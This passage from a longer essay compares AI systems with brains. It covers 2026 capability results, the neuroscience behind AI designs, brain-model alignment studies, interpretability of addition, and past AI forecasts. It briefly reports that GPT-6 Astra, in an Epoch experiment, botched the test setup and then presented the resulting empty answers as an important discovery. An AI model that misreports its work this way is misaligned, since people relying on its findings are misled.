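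Robotics is a better recent example of a skill acquired indirectly. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports large gains in controlling robots, even on tasks the company never explicitly trained the model to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its training data presumably includes much writing about robots and code for running them, so these tasks were not entirely new to it.

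### Mathematics, software and robots in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude could not have recalled the proof, because nobody had written one before.

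Progress in software is easier to plot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives people and models the same tasks and relates a model's chance of success to the time t that skilled people need. The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, and h is called its time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, one of 50 minutes, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

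The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that this changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

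The figures for ordinary work are much lower. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap probably comes from how people estimate the hours. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, so a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours may take an insider far less time. Part of the gap also comes from how the work is scored. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge the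 work as a whole than when a program scores it. Naam's criticism is convincing as a warning about task lengths, but OpenAI's success rate still doubled in seven months.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the physical skills of nine language models by having them control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor.

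None of the models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they left only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, which matters because Anthropic found in earlier tests that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly.

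Longer jobs were harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a test of complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories, in which nine models finished none of the 16 jobs when they controlled a full robot body. Fable 5.2 finished five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead. Even so, language models hold the top two places in a robot-control index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

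### Judgement, few examples and lasting memory

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

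An earlier round of the test shows more clearly how such work fails. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and then reported the empty answers as an important discovery about the models. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

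One would expect models trained this way to have difficulty with judgement, since a computer can score a program much more easily than a choice of research topic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. AI agents also have trouble with everyday errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes a test in which agents working with emails and calendars overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts at one task.

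Models also have trouble learning some things from a few examples. GPT-3 could already pick up the format of a task from a handful of examples in its input, but a less explicit standard is harder to learn. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its own graphic style, and the model produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues list finding patterns in examples among the things models do worst.

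Memory is limited for a related reason. Because the weights normally stay fixed in use, whatever a model works out during a job is lost unless software saves it. In the humanoid test, the models carried only the notes and code they had written from practice into the scored episodes. Notes can preserve a fact or a procedure, but a person who practises with a kettle also acquires a feel for it that would be hard to write down. Training the model further on each day's experience is difficult because a network tends to overwrite what it learned before when it is trained on new material. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" since the 1980s. Brains somehow avoid it, which is one of the better reasons to study them.

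### The words in a childhood and in a training set

Recordings of American families by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) imply that a child hears roughly two to seven million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of three English words for every four tokens, that is about 12 trillion words, or about 140,000 times the most a child would hear by that age. The companies with the strongest models in 2026 don't generally publish how much text they train on.

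The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways, because a child also sees, touches and acts. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, calculated that by the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the size of a very large collection of text. But visual data is highly repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason, so vision cannot be the whole explanation.

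Evolution also gave the child a head start that a new network lacks. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, far too little to specify every synapse, but it could easily encode good learning rules and a useful general layout. If so, a fair comparison would count some of evolution's trial and error as part of the child's training, though nobody knows how many words of training text that would equal.

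Competitors in the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, train language models on 100 million words or fewer. On the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entry in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. A machine that isn't built like a brain can therefore learn much of grammar from about as many words as a person encounters growing up. No model trained on so little text has shown anything like the general abilities of the leading systems. Building those systems may require less knowledge of the brain than copying it would, but it takes far more data than a person needs, and the computation needed for training grows with the data.

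### What AI took from neuroscience

The design of present systems draws partly on the brain. The artificial neuron comes from a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who reduced the nerve cell to a simple threshold unit. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) added a rule for learning the weights on the unit's inputs.

Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, can be traced just as clearly to brain research. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and "complex" cells that still respond when the edge moves slightly. Kunihiko Fukushima built layers of both kinds into his neocognitron (1980), which detected the same small patterns all over an image. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read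 handwritten postcodes. Even these early networks copied the cortex only loosely, because they used the same weights at every position, whereas each cell in the cortex has its own synapses.

Reward learning owes more to experiments on animal behaviour than to the study of neurons. Psychologists had proposed by 1972 that animals learn from the difference between the reward they expect and the reward they get. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this into a rule for computers, in which the error after each step is

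δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the reward the learner expected from its previous situation onwards, V(s′) is what it expects from now on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This rule from computer science helped to explain the brain in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as δ predicts.

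Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all large networks, did not come from the brain. It uses the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method in 1970 while studying rounding errors in computer programs, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986. In 1989, Francis Crick objected that real neurons have no known way to send such precise error signals backwards. The method also requires the backward path to use the same weights as the forward one, but Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that networks can learn even with fixed random weights on the backward path, so the brain may do something related.

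The transformer moved further from biology. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), largely because the recurrent networks of the time had to read a sentence one word at a time and so made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. The transformer replaced recurrent loops with self-attention. The word "attention" comes from psychology, but the mechanism grew out of earlier work on matching words between languages.

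Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the brain had been a vital source of ideas and would remain one. History supports the first claim, at least for the early ideas. But engineers borrowed only a few general principles, and they kept the parts that worked on their computers. Experiments can test the separate question of whether training has led some language models to resemble brains internally.

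### Learning from what people wrote

A stronger objection is that language models copy what brains produce, if not how brains work. Until recently, human brains produced every explanation, argument and computer program in the training text. On this view, the models' abilities come from human intelligence, and their success shows only that text preserves a lot of it.

Sutton now holds a version of this view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mimic people, and he doubted that they were a good example of his bitter lesson, since they depend heavily on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

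AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and surpassed programs trained on them, which shows that human examples are sometimes unnecessary. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate unlimited practice games. Nobody has produced a system with the breadth of a language model without training it on human text.

A model trained to imitate people can also outperform them. Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly the level of a casual club player, and reported in *Transcendence* (2024) that it could play at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so when the model always chose its most probable move, many of the mistakes cancelled out. The effect depended on variety in the training games, and a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way.

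Cancelling out errors cannot explain the Riemann proof, because there was no large set of nearly correct proofs to average. Claude did start from a century and a half of published mathematics, with a mathematician guiding it, but any human who proved the theorem would also start from earlier work. A person without language or teaching would not prove theorems either, yet nobody concludes from this that mathematicians merely copy their textbooks.

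The objection is right that someone had to have the ideas first, and brains were the only known source of them. A civilisation with no writing could not have built a language model, so these systems don't show that machines could have reached general abilities without help from existing minds. But engineers do have a large written record, and language models show that they can use it to build machines with general abilities without understanding in detail the brains that produced it.

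The models' dependence on text may also help explain why their abilities are so uneven. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* contrasts the Riemann proof with robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet. People have written far more about mathematics than about how hard to grip a wet plate. Other explanations are possible, because mathematics is also easy to check and a simulated hand is hard to control through written commands. If missing text is the main cause, practice with robots should close the gap without new knowledge of how the brain controls a hand.

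## Experiments that compare the workings of AI models and brains

Training could have led today's leading AI systems to some of the brain's solutions, even though engineers did not copy the brain to build them. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar camera-like eyes separately because there are few good ways to form an image, and the same may be true of handling language or vision. If training keeps producing the brain's methods, machine intelligence may have to resemble the brain even when nobody copies it, unless other methods work as well. Researchers investigate this by comparing activity inside models and brains, and by tracing how a model reaches its answers.

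### Predicting a brain from a model

Most comparisons measure how well a model's internal activity predicts brain recordings. Researchers give the model the same sentences or pictures that they show to people or monkeys. For each item, the activity of the model's units is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ … xₙ. Using part of the data, the researchers choose weights that bring

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

as close as possible to the response y recorded at one place in the brain. They then use the same weights to predict responses to items they had held back. The score is the correlation between predictions and recordings, divided by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the best correlation anyone could achieve with such noisy data.

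In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-xl, reached nearly 100% of the estimated maximum score on two sets and 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), but performance on the study's other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

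The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the ceilings were low. On the most reliable dataset, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so even a perfect score leaves about 90% of the variation in the recordings unexplained. Models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, also scored well above chance.

The study also held back its test data in a flawed way. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers choose the test scans at random, most have close neighbours among the scans used for fitting, and a predictor can do well just by exploiting that likeness. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a re-analysis by Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues, held back continuous stretches of data instead, and the link between next-word prediction and brain scores was no longer reliable.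 On two of the three datasets, a word's position and the rate at which words appeared predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-xl did. When combined with a fixed list of numbers for each word's meaning, they accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-xl could explain.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase accepted the criticism in *Open reviews* (2025) but warned against applying it to the whole field. The three datasets covered only 10, 5 and 5 people. A study of about 100 people had held back continuous stretches and still found that better next-word predictors matched the brain better. Language models do predict brain activity, and the dispute is mostly about how much of the match comes from more than simple properties of the text.

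### Whether better models are more like brains

As vision models became more accurate, they predicted brain activity better at first, then worse. Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, includes recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region used to recognise objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that scores on these recordings rose with accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate models, the scores fell. EVA-02, a 2023 model that labels pictures more accurately than people do, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a network from 2019.

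This is good evidence that a machine can match or exceed human ability at a task while becoming less like a brain. But the decline is not inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better.

The evidence on language is more mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes studies in which brain scores rise steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. It also describes a study in which the advantage of larger models shrinks or reverses when researchers correct for their larger number of units. With more units, researchers have more weights to adjust when fitting a model to brain data, which can raise its score even if the model is no more like a brain.

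*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 128 units from each. Size did not reliably predict the brain score. The study also tracked the models through training on 300 billion tokens. Their brain scores peaked after about 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. The models' grammar followed a similar course, but their knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

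Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, also found a plateau. Models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. This may be partly because the small models had fewer units to fit, since the study did not equalise the number. Compressing a model often damaged its grammar without lowering its brain score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model handles language well.

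A plateau does not prove that larger models have stopped resembling brains altogether. The language network does little of the brain's reasoning, so the abilities a model gains later might work more like other brain regions. The models in these studies are also all much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, whose internal activity outsiders generally cannot record.

### Why a good prediction does not show the same mechanism

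Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to rare words. A program that looks up each word's frequency in a table would predict the region's activity, even though the brain contains no such table. More generally, the fitting procedure can detect information that the brain and the model share, even if they compute it differently.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested whether the match between language models and brains depends on how the models process text. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. How well a model predicted each brain region hardly changed from layer to layer. If the layers corresponded to successive stages of processing in the brain, different layers should have predicted different regions best.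 Model activity that reflected the surrounding words did not consistently predict brain activity better than a fixed list of numbers for each word. Yang and colleagues conclude that models and brains share stable information about words, and that the match reveals little about shared computation. They mainly tested BERT-type models, which are old and small by current standards.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a harder test. A model's activity had to predict brain activity better than several decoys did, such as the same model activity shifted in time. The model also had to pass further tests of whether its pattern of matches resembled a real brain's. None of the 146 cases passed. But in one dataset, one person's brain activity also failed to match another's well enough to pass a version of the test, which makes the models' failure less informative, at least for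 that dataset.

Experiments that change brain activity or a model are more convincing than correlations. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers used a language model to pick sentences predicted to excite or quieten the brain's language network, and the sentences had those effects on new participants. The network's response depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to predict brain activity badly did worse on language tests, while models trained to predict it well did better. The information that models share with brains therefore seems useful for language, though the two may still process it differently.

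### Whether models converge on one another

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI models are converging on a shared way of representing the world. They reasoned that images and text both come from the same underlying reality, so a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that reality in a similar way. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

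To test this, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item i, they found the k other items that model A represents most similarly, N_A(i), and did the same for model B. Their measure of agreement is the average over all items of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues measured how closely vision models and language models agree on which items are similar. If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model are also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, that item scores 0.3. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

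Later work disputes how much of the convergence is real. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that similarity scores can rise with model size for purely statistical reasons, and that choosing the best-matching layers also inflates them. They corrected for both effects by comparing the scores with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but most of the trend in measures of the whole arrangement disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the way the correction handles the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence of the whole arrangement remains possible.

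*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with random weights were more alike (similarity of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the likeness comes from the models' shared architecture. The trained models were more alike in how they represented their input than in the processing that led to an answer. These figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from the similarity measure CKA. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used CKA to compare models with brains, it gave similar scores whether the model received the real sentences or random strings of tokens.

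Even strong convergence among models would not show that they were converging on the brain's solution. Most of them share the transformer design, and they learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so they could be converging on the human record of the world more than on the world itself.

### Grid cells in artificial networks

For a while, navigation provided the best example of a network developing a brain mechanism on its own. As a rat crosses a room, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at a set of points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position from its speed and turns, a task called path integration. Some of its units developed similar lattices. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like units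 even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, though they needed suitable training settings to reproduce grid cells in navigation.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete objected in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) that grid cells had appeared in earlier models mainly because the modellers, knowing what they hoped to find, chose settings that produced them. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Nearly all learned the task, but only about a tenth developed anything like grid cells. The result depended heavily on how the modellers encoded the correct position during training. In the most successful models, the network had to reproduce the activity of simulated "place cells", each of which fires at one location. Grids emerged when the modellers surrounded that location with a ring of suppressed activity, for which there was little biological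 evidence.

Mathematical theory has since given a better account of why brains use grids. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), grids are the most efficient code when the brain must both record the animal's position and update it from the animal's movements. For recording position alone, cells that each fire at several random places would be more efficient. On this account, a network can be expected to develop grids only if the modeller gives it the same needs as the brain. Most of Schaeffer's networks kept track of their position well without grids.

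### How models add

Brain recordings are too coarse to show an algorithm step by step, but researchers can inspect and change every number in an artificial network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable things such as "a number ending in 6". They traced how features influenced one another, then checked the results by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

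To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths gave the right answer.

When asked how it did the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add from the much larger number of texts in which getting a sum right improved its predictions. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. Tracing has limits too, and Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

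Claude's method differs from the one taught in schools, but it may not differ much from the brain's. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported in 1999 that people use partly different brain areas to estimate a sum and to calculate it exactly. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer. Nobody has traced how neurons add 36 and 59, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

A stranger method turned up in a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) worked out the whole procedure. The network turns each of the two numbers, a and b, into positions on several circles, using sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. It then combines them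 in a way that matches the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles. The cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct c gets the highest score.

The network needs several circles because one barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The researchers confirmed the procedure by showing that removing the frequencies it used ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm.

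The network learned to use trigonometry without being taught it, and children do not learn to add this way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different method for the same task, even with similar training. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three medium-sized language models also represent numbers partly as positions on circles. This may look very unlike human reasoning, but brains use a loosely similar code for location. Each group of grid cells is active at regularly spaced locations, and groups with different spacings together identify one place.

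### Shortcut learning

Some of the methods that networks learn work only under the conditions in which the networks were trained. Robert Geirhos and colleagues called this "shortcut learning" in a 2020 paper. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. In one example, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so this was a useful clue, but it stopped working on images from other hospitals.

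Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of pictures that help them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts that affect a neural network's decision. The overlap increased as networks became more accurate, but fell sharply among the most accurate ones, which often relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. Using such cues is not always a mistake, because a background can carry real information about what is in a picture, but they become shortcuts when they stop working outside the original collection of pictures.

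*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested whether three language models trained to reason used shortcuts to solve puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models received the puzzles as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface details, such as the numbers that stood for colours, more often than people's did. This evidence is only suggestive, because a stated rule may not be the one the model used, as Claude's account of its addition shows. Newer models may do better. Still, right answers on a familiar test are weak evidence that a machine has learned what a person would have learned from the same examples.

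### Testing brain-inspired designs

If the brain's design has advantages that ordinary networks lack, adding parts of that design to a network should improve it. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, by Guan Wang and colleagues (June 2025), seemed to show this. It described a network, HRM, with one module that plans slowly and another that handles details quickly, modelled on the brain's hierarchy and its different timescales. HRM had only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples, yet it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of grid puzzles like those above.

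In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reports its tests of HRM. The model scored 32% on a hidden set, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then changed one component at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points, even though HRM used more computation. The outer loop, which feeds the network's answer back in to be improved, mattered much more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

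The network also received, with each question, a number identifying the puzzle instead of the puzzle's worked examples. It had to learn during training which rule went with each number, so it could not attempt a puzzle absent from its training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%. Most of its success therefore came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from a general skill at reasoning.

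The Tiny Recursive Model, an even simpler system that applies a single small network repeatedly, did better. It scored 45% with 7 million weights, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). It also depends on identifiers, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that its score fell to zero when the identifiers were blank or random.

These tests count against HRM's brain-like hierarchy, but not against every idea from the brain. Feeding a model's output back into it is a form of recurrence, which occurs throughout the brain. But engineers had already combined recurrence with transformers for their own reasons, so its success doesn't show that they needed neuroscience to find it.

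Spiking language models copy a more basic feature of the brain, communication by pulses, which could save energy on suitable chips. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) describes spiking versions of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, in which each unit conveys a value through the timing of its pulse. The spiking version of the large BERT model scored 82.3 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 85.3 for the original. The spiking version of the largest GPT-2 lost more. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, rose from 20.4 to 26.6, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 51.2% to 39.4%.

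*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) reports that another partly brain-like model, with about 5 billion weights, nearly matched Qwen3-4B-base, an ordinary language model of similar size. But its developers built it by converting an ordinary transformer and training the result on only 14 billion more tokens, so most of its abilities came from the original transformer. This shows that a partly brain-like machine can use abilities that an ordinary network learned, but not that spikes make those abilities easier to acquire.

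The best recent result for borrowing from the brain used recordings of brain activity rather than brain-like architecture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an experiment that adjusted the internal activity of ten language models along directions they shared with human brain scans. Their accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points, and training on language alone did not provide the same gain. This supports the proposal, described earlier, to train ordinary models on brain data. The models could already reason to some extent without brain data, so it may be useful but not necessary.

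### What would count as the same

Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model works like a brain. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains why the choice of standard matters. Almost any two representations will match on a small sample if the matching rules are loose enough, but models of different sizes will generally fail to match if the rules require every distance to be equal. A claim of convergence therefore means little unless the researcher specifies what has to match and on which inputs.

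*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) proposes a test for models of visual areas based on comparisons between real brains. A visual area in one person's brain resembles some areas of another person's brain more than others, and a good model of that area should show the same pattern. Models that predicted an area equally well differed sharply on this test. The paper suggests that ordinary prediction scores may be good enough for choosing a useful tool, but that claims that a model and a brain compute in similar ways need stronger evidence.

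The strictest standard, emulation, requires a model to reproduce the brain's internal causal steps. None of the trained models above was built to meet it, and researchers know too little about the brain's steps to check whether any of them meets it by accident. By looser standards, models and brains partly overlap in how they represent words and objects, though in vision the overlap has shrunk as models improved. Where researchers have fully traced a model's procedure, as with modular addition, the model gets correct answers by a method that is nothing like the one people learn.

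## How forecasts and expert surveys about the route to AI have fared

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence, and many of the predictions assume a particular route. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked against what happened.

### Waiting for brain-sized computers

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of the figure he later settled on. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He expected machines with human abilities to follow. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and several forecasters, gives a reason for this last step. Evolution turned that much computation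 into general intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers with the same amount shouldn't find it very hard.

The hardware came early, with Japan's Earth Simulator passing 10^13 operations per second in 2002, but nobody knew what program would make it, or Roadrunner six years later, intelligent. Moravec's calculation also covered only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one.

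Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and expected cheaper machines. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations a second by 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost about $1,600 at the end of 2022, provides roughly 50 to 400 times less computation per dollar than that, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The date looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did to most people in 2005, but the route does not, since the leading systems owe little to recent neuroscience and most of the brain remains unexplained.

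Forecasts about copying the brain have been less accurate. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that his field could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which grew out of his proposal, spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023. It produced useful brain atlases and computing tools, but no working copy of a human brain.

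### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, dealt with Moravec's omission by estimating training compute, meaning all the operations used to produce a model. Her report for Open Philanthropy became the best-known forecast of its kind. It forecasts "transformative AI", or AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who argue about the report often treat this as the same thing as AGI, which is defined by ability rather than impact.

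Cotra starts from a brain speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and allows a trained model ten times as much, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. She then estimates training compute from six biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology. The smallest is the computation a brain does while growing up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP.

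The largest is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that the typical animal over that period was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system doing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Three of the other anchors assume a brain-sized network that engineers train in the way they did in 2020, so that

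training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

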